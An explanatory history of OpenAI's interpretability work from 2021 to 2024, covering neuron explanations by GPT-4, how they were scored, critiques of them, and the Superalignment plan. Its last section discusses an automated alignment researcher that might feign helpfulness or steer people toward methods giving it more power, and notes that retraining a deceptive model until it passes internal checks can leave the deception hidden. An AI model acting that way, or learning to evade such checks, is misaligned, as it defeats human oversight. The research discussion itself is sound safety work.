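# OpenAI's interpretability research since 2021

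## What was left after the Clarity team's departures, 2021 to 2022

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and its activations, the numbers its units take on for a particular input. Developers choose a network's design and training data, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. They also cannot always infer that procedure from the outputs, because a model that relies on a biased shortcut may produce the same text as one that does not.

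OpenAI has had two interpretability groups. The Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, mostly studied networks that recognize images. It broke up around the end of 2020, when Olah and others left to found Anthropic. A second group formed within OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems act as people intend. This group published its first large result in May 2023 and has since worked on splitting a language model's activations into interpretable parts, finding the internal causes of bad behavior, and training models to be easier to interpret. Much of its vocabulary comes from the Clarity team.

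### How a transformer processes a sentence

GPT models are transformers, a type of network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Before the model runs, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the sentence *The cat chased its tail*, assuming each word is one token, the model should give *tail* a high probability when it reaches *its*.

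For every token the transformer keeps a running vector, i.e. a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At the start, the vector for *its* encodes little beyond the word itself and its position. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

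x → x + attention(x, earlier tokens) → x + MLP(x)

where x stands at each step for the current vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at *its* into probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every token by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at *its* might encode "an owner is wanted here", and the key at *cat* "a noun that can own things". The head takes the dot product of the query at *its* with the key of each token so far, scales these scores, and converts them into weights that add up to one. If *cat* receives a weight of 0.9, then nine tenths of what the head passes to *its* comes from the value vector at *cat*. The residual stream at *its* now carries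 the information that the owner is a cat, and *tail* becomes a good guess. (This head is invented for illustration. Real ones are rarely so tidy.)

The MLP works on each token separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one activation per token:

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the vector the neuron reads, w is the neuron's weights, b is a constant, and f is a function that turns negative numbers into zero or close to zero. The neuron then adds a second learned vector, multiplied by a, to the residual stream. A neuron that responded to animals might have the activations 0, 5, 0, 2 and 1 on the five words of the example. The activation at *its* would be 2 because the attention head had already brought the information about the cat to that position.

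### Features, circuits and superposition

Some neurons stand for one thing, as the animal neuron does, but others don't. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the Clarity team's program, proposed a looser unit, the feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes the combination is a single neuron. In other cases, "animal" might be 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, and a researcher who looked at either neuron alone would miss it.

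A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In the example sentence, a circuit might run from a cat feature at the second word, through the attention head, to neurons that raise the probability of *tail*. The circuits in *Zoom In* come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons detects cars, and its incoming weights show that wheel detectors excite it when they fire in the lower part of its field of view, and window detectors excite it when they fire in the upper part.

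Many neurons are hard to analyze this way. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic, and they checked that this one was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The problem is worse in circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which ones matter.

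Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, but three features would be useful: cats, cars and music. Each feature can be represented by one of three arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its arrow. If only a cat is present, at strength 1, the reading for cats is 1 and the readings for cars and music are both −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes these two errors, so two units can represent three features without loss when only one is present. If a cat and a car are present together, however, the readings for both fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little error when features seldom occur together,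 and more when they often do. It is also more useful in larger layers, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

InceptionV1 provided some evidence that features don't share neurons merely because their concepts are related. One layer of the network has a neuron that cleanly detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the two concepts were separate before the network mixed them. Sparse autoencoders, a later response to this problem, are second networks trained to separate overlapping features.

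Watching activations can only show that a neuron or attention head correlates with some property of the text. To find out whether it affects the model's output, researchers intervene. In ablation, they remove a unit's influence by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts (mean ablation), and observe what changes. The average is often safer, since zero may be a value the rest of the network never normally receives. If ablating the attention head in the example makes *tail* much less likely, the head was contributing to that prediction. In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract one, while the model runs. Adding a "company" direction at *its* might shift the likely next word from *tail* to *rivals*. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, recounts a real case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Researchers at Anthropic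 amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The Clarity team and its break-up

The Clarity team worked slowly and by hand. Olah and colleagues offered seven separate arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. These included generating images that maximize a neuron's activation, rotating real images until the neuron stopped firing and a neighboring one started, and setting the weights of a curve detector by hand to show that it behaved much like the learned one. They described spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, yet they still could not rule out that a neuron occasionally fired for some other reason. The team also had safety uses in mind. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly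 alters a network and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. It also describes early work on model diffing, the systematic comparison of two models' internals, which OpenAI's later group took up again.

The departures became public on 29 December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom it did not name. According to comments under a forum post of the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Olah and Jack Clark had said on Twitter that they were leaving too. Amodei has since written that he left with Olah to start Anthropic, and Olah's website lists him as a co-founder of Anthropic who previously led interpretability research at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) dates Olah's leadership of the team to 2018 to 2020. Anthropic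 started work in 2021, so that often-quoted year better fits the start of the company than the decision to leave OpenAI.

On 4 March 2021, members of the old team published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The paper lists Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Michael Petrov at OpenAI, Shan Carter at another company, Observable, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert with no affiliation. These six had written *Zoom In* a year earlier, so half of them remained at OpenAI. The paper studies CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and reports neurons that fire for one concept in several forms, such as photographs, drawings and written words. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) described Goh as OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity and reported his estimate that a majority of CLIP's neurons show some evidence of responding to a concept in several forms.

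OpenAI published very little interpretability research after the departures. The last articles in the Clarity team's series on circuits came out in the online journal Distill in early 2021, and no well-known interpretability paper from OpenAI followed until May 2023. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton (2022), then an employee, wrote that most interpretability research at the company had stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team were still there, but most of them had moved to other work. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Mira Murati had reviewed a draft of the post, and in 2026 Hilton warned readers that many of its claims no longer hold. Neither fact weakens his account much, because it describes 2022 and management would have had little reason to add something so unflattering to the company.

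Alignment research as a whole was in better shape. Hilton estimated that it had about 30 researchers, compared with roughly 100 working on making models more capable. Of the seven people in the main alignment group at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. The group's new head, Jan Leike, had joined soon after the departures. Interpretability research at OpenAI restarted in this group rather than in what was left of Clarity.

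### The 2022 alignment plan

*Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu published for OpenAI on 24 August 2022, gives the motive for the restart. Its plan has three pillars. One is training models on human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is trained toward what they prefer. This was already OpenAI's main method for the models it sold, but it relies on people being able to tell good work from bad, which will get harder as tasks become more difficult. Another pillar is therefore training models to help people evaluate outputs. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries, on average, when they had critical comments written by a model.

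The third pillar in OpenAI's list is to train AI systems to do alignment research. Leike, Schulman and Wu reasoned that nobody knows of an alignment method that keeps working however capable models become, and that finding one is probably very hard. They proposed the more modest goal of building a system that makes progress on alignment faster and better than people can, and using it to look for the methods its successors will need. Researchers would spend more and more time reviewing its work and less producing their own.

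The plan depends heavily on reviewing alignment research being easier than doing it. The three researchers claimed that it is, "especially when provided with evaluation assistance", but offered no experiment to show this. The plan also assumes that the system can be fairly narrow. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and a language model can do many of the tasks as writing or coding, without free access to the internet. The researchers acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it is not itself aligned. In that case the plan would provide little help where it is most needed. They also acknowledged that an AI assistant used for evaluation could amplify its own subtle biases.

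The plan mentions interpretability only among its limitations, not as one of its pillars. OpenAI says there that it is "currently underinvested in" interpretability and robustness, and invites people to apply for jobs. This agrees with what Hilton wrote in the same month.

OpenAI returned to interpretability by treating it as a task for the third pillar. In May 2023, it announced under that heading that it had used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in another language model. Its reasoning started from a problem the Clarity team had also faced, which was that people had to inspect neurons by hand. A determined group could hope to get through the around 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, but GPT-2, a small language model by the standards of 2023, has 307,200. Describing what a neuron responds to is a short writing task, which a language model can repeat as often as the available computing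 power allows. The descriptions might also improve as the models that write them do.

The contributions section of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) shows who made up the new group. William Saunders and Wu led the project, and Leike and Wu managed the people on it. Saunders also devised the original method for scoring explanations. Two of the ten authors, Cammarata and Goh, came from the Clarity team. Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. Goh had a smaller part and suggested one of the activation functions the group tested. Steven Bills, Dan Mossing, Henk Tillman and Leo Gao did much of the experimental work, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, contributed ideas. The acknowledgments thank Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team for their comments.

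## Neuron explanations written by GPT-4, 2023

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI released a method that uses language models in three roles. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained. The explainer writes a short description of what one of those neurons responds to. The simulator predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. The subject was GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

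Saunders, who managed the interpretability team, told TechCrunch that the team wanted ways to anticipate the problems an AI system will have and to know whether people can trust its answers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quotes the interview. The team used GPT-2 XL only as a test case.

### From activations to an explanation

To gather the text GPT-4 would use to explain GPT-2's neurons, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded the activation of every neuron at every token. They then selected the excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) reports that they used 60,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the top five, or about 0.008%. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class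 notes on the method, gives the figures as 50,000 and 20. On either account, GPT-4 wrote each explanation from a tiny and extreme sample.

The prompt gives a few solved examples of the task, then lists each excerpt one token per line, with the neuron's activation next to each token. GPT-4 replies with a phrase such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". Lee and colleagues measured an average of 2,338 tokens per prompt in this format, so the explanation prompts for all 307,200 neurons would total around 720 million tokens, excluding scoring.

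According to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers found that excerpts with high activations led to better explanations than random ones. A random excerpt usually contains nothing that activates a given neuron, so GPT-4 would receive a column of near-zero values. But using only the highest-activating excerpts leaves out the neuron's moderate activations. If a neuron fires strongly on days of the week and half as strongly on the names of cities, the top five excerpts may contain only days.

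### Simulating the neuron and scoring the explanation

GPT-4 will produce a plausible phrase for any neuron, even one that has no simple function, so the explanation needs to be tested. The simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt without its activations, then predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would fire on each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 study of such methods, uses a scale from 0 to 10 in its version of this step. OpenAI's version needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to different tokens, as well as the text it writes. Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator because OpenAI did not provide those probabilities for GPT-4.

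The score is the Pearson correlation between the real and the simulated activations:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the neuron's real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test excerpts. The score is 1 if the real and simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

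This example uses two candidate explanations and the text *Rain fell on Paris and Rome*, with each word as one token. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rain | fell | on | Paris | and | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Simulated from "European capitals" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated from "the city of Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, so their differences from the average are −2, −2, −1, 6, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 50. The simulation for "European capitals" averages 3, so its differences are −3, −3, −3, 6, −3 and 6, whose squares add up to 108. Multiplying the two lists of differences token by token and adding the results gives 63, so the score is 63/√(50 × 108), or about 0.86. The same calculation for "the city of Paris" gives 54/√(50 × 67.5), or about 0.93.

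The narrower explanation scores higher even though it doesn't cover Rome. The neuron responded weakly to Rome, and the phrase "European capitals" gave the simulator no basis for predicting a weaker response to Rome than to Paris. On another excerpt, where the neuron fired strongly on Rome, the broader explanation could score higher. The correlation also ignores scale, so doubling all the simulator's predictions would not change the score. If the neuron's activation never varies over the test excerpts, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

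### Which excerpts to test on

That last case is common enough to be a practical problem, because many neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens, so if the firings are spread independently, the sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case for later versions of the method, in which a hypothetical unit responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, and the test then cannot distinguish a correct explanation from one that leaves out Los Angeles.

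OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by also reporting "top-and-random" scores, based on a mix of excerpts with very high activations and randomly chosen ones. The published scores used five of each, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Atkinson and Feucht add a second reason for the mix. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does, and the researchers still wanted to know whether their method would work if someone solved that problem. The top excerpts tend to show the neuron's strongest meaning, so they better approximate a neuron with only one meaning.

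A top-and-random score therefore measures only whether the explanation fits the neuron's strongest activations and predicts low values on ordinary text. Scores on random text alone are lower. Explanations that are too broad can also score well on the mixed test. The paper by Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first on the team to notice that explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own version of the method, illustrated the weakness with the word *stop*. If a neuron fires on *stop* only in certain contexts, a simulator can mark the word in every context and still achieve a high correlation, because the test excerpts contain few cases of *stop* on which the neuron does not fire.

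### Checking the score against people and against ablation

The correlation measures agreement between GPT-2's activations and GPT-4's predictions, so a high score does not guarantee that people will find an explanation good. Because GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, an explanation could in principle work as a private code that lets the simulator predict the neuron well but means nothing to a human reader. Contractors therefore evaluated explanations too, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the contractors preferred the ones with higher scores. This makes a private code unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because people who judge a neuron from a few extreme excerpts can make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

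The other check was on GPT-2's behavior. In ablation scoring, the researchers ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. For comparison they replaced the activations with the neuron's average, i.e. mean ablation. The score is

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

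where each change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the unmodified model's output, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. If the simulated activations leave GPT-2's output exactly as it was, the score is 1. If they do no better than the average value, it is 0, and it can fall below 0 if they do worse. For instance, with invented numbers, if mean ablation changes the output by 0.010 and the simulation by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6.

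Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the two methods because it weighs errors by their effect on the model. But it needs extra runs of GPT-2 for every neuron. The researchers used the correlation score for most of the work after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. A perfect ablation score would show that the predicted activations are close enough to replace the neuron's real ones, but not what the rest of GPT-2 uses the neuron for.

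### Scores for GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, working from the released data, counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain neurons drawn at random from every layer, using the original prompt, the average score was 0.12. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, which probably lowered the average somewhat.

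Most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were "not very interesting", in OpenAI's words, and GPT-4 failed to explain well many that the researchers did find interesting. To find neurons that respond to more than individual words, the researchers compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that predicts a neuron's average activation for each token, ignoring context. Dan Mossing used such comparisons to find neurons for similes, for example. Steven Bills found others that depend on context, including one that responds to a break in a pattern.

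Explanations scored lower for neurons in later layers, and much lower for neurons in larger models. OpenAI suggested that the two results are related, since later layers may be harder to explain. This is a problem for a method meant for OpenAI's largest models. Human contractors explained neurons better than GPT-4 did, so some of the low scores reflect GPT-4's mistakes. The paper's results aren't enough to fully distinguish these cases from neurons that have no short explanation.

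OpenAI released the explanations together with the activations behind them. According to the README of its code repository, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the dataset includes, for each neuron, the top-activating excerpts, samples from several ranges of activation, fully random samples, the scored explanations with their simulations, and the other neurons and tokens most strongly connected to that neuron. In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 Small, but warned that their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the method differed. In August it disclosed that it had mistakenly run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, which made the recorded activations inaccurate. In GPT-2 Small the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by 0.17 or more. OpenAI said that the models behaved very similarly with either function.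 The error is unlikely to matter for strong activations, but it could change whether a very weak one counts as zero.

### Attempts to raise the scores

OpenAI tried several ways to improve the explanations, and most helped to some degree. One was revision, which raised scores. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the researchers ran these through GPT-2 to see how the neuron responded, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the results. For the invented neuron above, a counterexample to "European capitals" might be a sentence about Madrid and Vienna. If the neuron did not activate on it, GPT-4 would have evidence, unavailable in the top excerpts, that the explanation should be narrower.

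Stronger explainers wrote better explanations, although the gains were slow. Larger simulators also did better, but still not as well as people. These results gave some support to the hope in the 2022 alignment plan that such methods would improve along with the models. However, the models being explained also grow, and scores dropped sharply for larger ones.

Another experiment changed the model being explained instead of the model writing the explanations. Wu trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and explanations of their neurons received higher scores. This approach doesn't help explain an existing model, because it requires training a new one. But it was early evidence that interpretability depends on choices made in training, an idea OpenAI's group returned to in 2025.

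The largest gain came from giving up on single neurons. If features lie along directions that combine many neurons, a search over directions might find something easier to explain than any individual neuron. Gao's procedure started from a random direction in one layer. Its activation on a token is a weighted sum of the activations of the layer's neurons, and the procedure repeated two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction from its top excerpts, and the simulator predicts its activations from the explanation.
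2. With those predictions held fixed, the program adjusts the weights of the direction to make its real activations correlate better with them.

The second step works because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so calculus can be used to work out whether to raise or lower each one. Adjusting the weights changes the direction and may change its top excerpts, so GPT-4 then explains it again. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

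This result fits the superposition hypothesis, but the comparison favors the directions because the search adjusted them to match an explanation, whereas nobody adjusted the neurons. A layer with 6,400 neurons has so many possible combinations that some will match almost any simple description. A high score shows that an explainable direction exists in the layer, but not whether GPT-2 uses it. OpenAI later trained sparse autoencoders, which instead find directions based on how well a few of them at a time can reconstruct the model's activations.

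Real neurons have no known correct explanations, so the researchers also made 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns designed by hand to fit a known explanation, which a solver has to recover. Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to test simpler prompts. Instead of listing an activation after every token, their "Summary" prompt gives the plain text of each excerpt followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. It uses 959 tokens on average instead of 2,338. They scored each proposed explanation by comparing numerical representations of its text and the true explanation's, with identical texts scoring 1. With GPT-4 as explainer, the original prompt averaged 0.856 and Summary 0.866. They described the differences as borderline statistically significant, given so few puzzles.

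On real neurons, the shorter prompt clearly helped GPT-3.5, a weaker explainer than GPT-4, raising its average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, rated explanations from the shorter prompt, Summary, 4.3 out of 5 and those from the original 3.5. With GPT-4, neither measure differed significantly between the prompts. The better prompt thus made the method cheaper but did little to raise the low scores of most neurons.

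### Limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI listed several limitations when it published the work. It had asked GPT-4 for short explanations, but some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly, because they are polysemantic or respond to a concept that people have no word for. The method also explains a neuron only as a function of the input text, and does not cover its effects on later layers. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The explanation "periods" fits whether the neuron causes the model to capitalize the next word or adds one to a count of sentences.

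The method also does not show what makes a neuron fire. The explanation describes a correlation between the text and the activation, which may not hold for text unlike the test excerpts. This seriously limits its use in safety work, because a researcher looking for deception would want to know what a model does in unusual situations, where a correlation found in ordinary text is least reliable. OpenAI acknowledged that such techniques were still a long way from revealing behaviors like dishonesty, and that the procedure required a lot of computing power. OpenAI's longer-term goals were to explain whole circuits and to have models form and test hypotheses as a human researcher would.

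### The test by Huang and colleagues

In September 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and three colleagues examined the explanations of 300 neurons, drawn at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron fires on the things the explanation describes and on nothing else. Saunders and Henk Tillman, from OpenAI's team, discussed the study's design with them.

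The researchers tested separately whether a neuron fires on everything that fits its explanation and whether it fires on anything else. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases matching the explanation and put each in a sentence. The neuron had an activation above zero for 64% of the matching phrases, a figure the researchers call precision. They checked the generated sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones. For the second test, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the explanation. Only 50% did, a figure they call recall. The explanations' average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the original explanations are far better than chance.

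The errors in the explanations are easy to recognize. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on *Wednesday* but not *Thursday*, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, explained as responding to the word *most* and to comparison, fired on *most people* but not *most talented*. An appendix to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* lists cases where the explanation covered words like *negligible* and *minor*, but the neuron also fired on their opposites, *drastic* and *major*.

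The recall figure is a somewhat unfair test of OpenAI's claim, which was only that the explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, including faint ones that the explainer was never shown. The precision figure is stronger evidence against the explanations, because even a faint response counted as a success and more than a third of the matching phrases still produced none.

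Huang and colleagues also showed that a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on *2000*, and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain *2000*, so the simulation matches the neuron on them. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains *2001*. If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. Across the 300 neurons they tested, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the more accurate explanations. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is weak evidence about whether an explanation scoring 0.8 is usually better than one scoring 0.2.

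Their other experiment tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. For example, the model should answer 2024 to the prompt *The year after 2023 is*. The researchers ran the model on that prompt but gave a neuron explained as "years" the activation it has for *The year after 2000 is*. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They applied such swaps to groups of neurons, with tasks on numbers, verb tense, time expressions and locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%. For each task they made three rankings of a layer's neurons, one based on the GPT-4 explanations and their scores, one based on how closely each neuron's measured activation tracked the concept in the test inputs, and one random. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of each ranking, up to the whole layer.

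On most tasks, swapping the neurons picked out by the GPT-4 explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Only the explanations about numbers did better than chance. Ranking neurons by measured activation worked much better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking, still well over a thousand, accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

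This result may partly reflect the choice of unit, since a single neuron seems too small for causal experiments, whatever its explanation. OpenAI also had not claimed that its explanations described effects on the output. But the ranking by activation also used neurons and succeeded where the explanations failed, so the choice of unit cannot be the whole reason, although that ranking had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves. For most of these tasks, using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked no better than choosing at random.

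Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and anyone testing the explanation has to decide. They suggested that a programming language might work better. That would remove the ambiguity but lose much of the appeal of the explanations, which anyone can read and GPT-4 can write without special training.

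### How others reused and revised the method

The method of explaining, simulating and scoring spread quickly, partly because OpenAI had released the code. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse the internals of language models, adapted the method to new models. Its *oai_token-act-pair* version keeps OpenAI's default prompts and applies them, for example, to units inside Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with GPT-4o as the explainer. A version from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, instructs the explainer to be more concise and to leave out wording such as "phrases related to", which Huang and colleagues had criticized. It also shows the explainer which next tokens the unit makes more likely, providing some information about the unit's effect on the output, which OpenAI's original method lacked.

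Summarize and Score (SASC), published by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues in the same year as OpenAI's paper, tests explanations differently. It has a language model write new text that fits the explanation, then measures how much more strongly the unit responds to that text than to unrelated text. This catches explanations that are too broad, at least when the generated text includes cases to which the unit does not respond. On artificial units whose correct explanations were known, SASC recovered 88% of the explanations, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could draw on. Atkinson and Feucht caution that these figures may be inflated because the texts came from the same dataset as the correct explanations.

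MAIA, an agent developed by Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, comes closer to OpenAI's goal of a model that tests hypotheses as a researcher does. It works mainly on image models. To find out what a neuron responds to, for example, a version of GPT-4 that can process images looks up the images that activate the neuron most, generates or edits others, observes the neuron's response, and plans the next experiment. By editing an image, it can check whether a neuron responds to a dog or to the grass behind it, which a fixed set of top excerpts may never reveal. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an earlier method that does not run experiments, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

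In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the unit. The passages include 20 random ones that don't activate it, and the rest come from across the unit's range of activations, including weak ones. This is easier than the simulator's task of predicting a number for every token, and smaller, cheaper models can do it reliably, so researchers can test each explanation on more text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five cheaper scoring techniques, including one that scores explanations of what happens when researchers intervene on a unit. It also found the latents of sparse autoencoders much more interpretable than neurons. By then most of this work, including OpenAI's, had moved from neurons to latents.

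Researchers were still using the original score in 2026. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, uses the same correlation between predicted and true activations as its score, and *LINE* (2026) does so for neurons in image models. Zhang and Wang call Bills and colleagues' procedure the standard way to interpret the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Several papers from the same year give reasons to distrust these scores, though. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. If that holds generally, a score of 0.5 from one paper cannot be fairly compared with 0.6 from another unless both used the same prompts, models and excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the test data. As a hypothetical example, if the strongest activation always came near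 the middle of an excerpt, a simulator could earn a decent score by guessing the middle, regardless of the explanation.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested language models as simulators in a related setting, where they predict a whole model's behavior from an explanation of the concepts it uses. Scores with and without an explanation overlapped strongly unless the researchers anonymized the material. A capable simulator can apparently predict much of the behavior from its own knowledge, and simulators have become far more capable since GPT-4. A score therefore means little without a control, such as the same simulator's score with no explanation or with an explanation of a different neuron.

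## Interpretability in the Superalignment team, and the team's end in 2024

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, two months after the neuron explanations, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. The team included the alignment researchers behind the explanations, and Sutskever and Leike would lead it together. OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models) to the problem.

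As in 2022, OpenAI expected training on human feedback to fail once people could no longer judge a model's outputs, and it again planned to use AI systems to do alignment research. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on a vast amount of compute. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said on Twitter that most of the existing alignment team had joined the new one.

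Leike described the plan in more detail that month in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Counting back from the deadline, he wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and to have it mostly built by mid-2026. His team had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much.

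### Checking the automated researcher from the inside

Leike worried that an automated researcher doing most of the alignment work might present results in a way that led people to adopt methods that gave it, or related systems, more power. A model that honestly tries to help and one that only pretends to might produce the same work, so the team needed a way to tell them apart.

OpenAI planned to train the model, validate it, and then stress-test the whole procedure. The training signal would come from scalable oversight, the AI-assisted evaluation already in the 2022 plan. Interpretability was part of validation, in which the team would automate the search for bad behavior and for "problematic internals". The neuron explanations were an early attempt at the latter. For the stress test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their techniques detected them,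 much as in the Clarity team's auditing game.

Scalable oversight would shape the model, whereas Leike wanted validation to provide independent evidence about the result, which meant not training the model to pass the validation tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have 100 candidate models, 20 of them deceptive, and a test of internals that flags 18 of the deceptive models and none of the honest ones. If they discard the flagged models, 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive. If they instead retrain the flagged models until they pass, some may become honest, but others may still be deceptive in ways the test misses, so passing is much weaker evidence that a model is honest.

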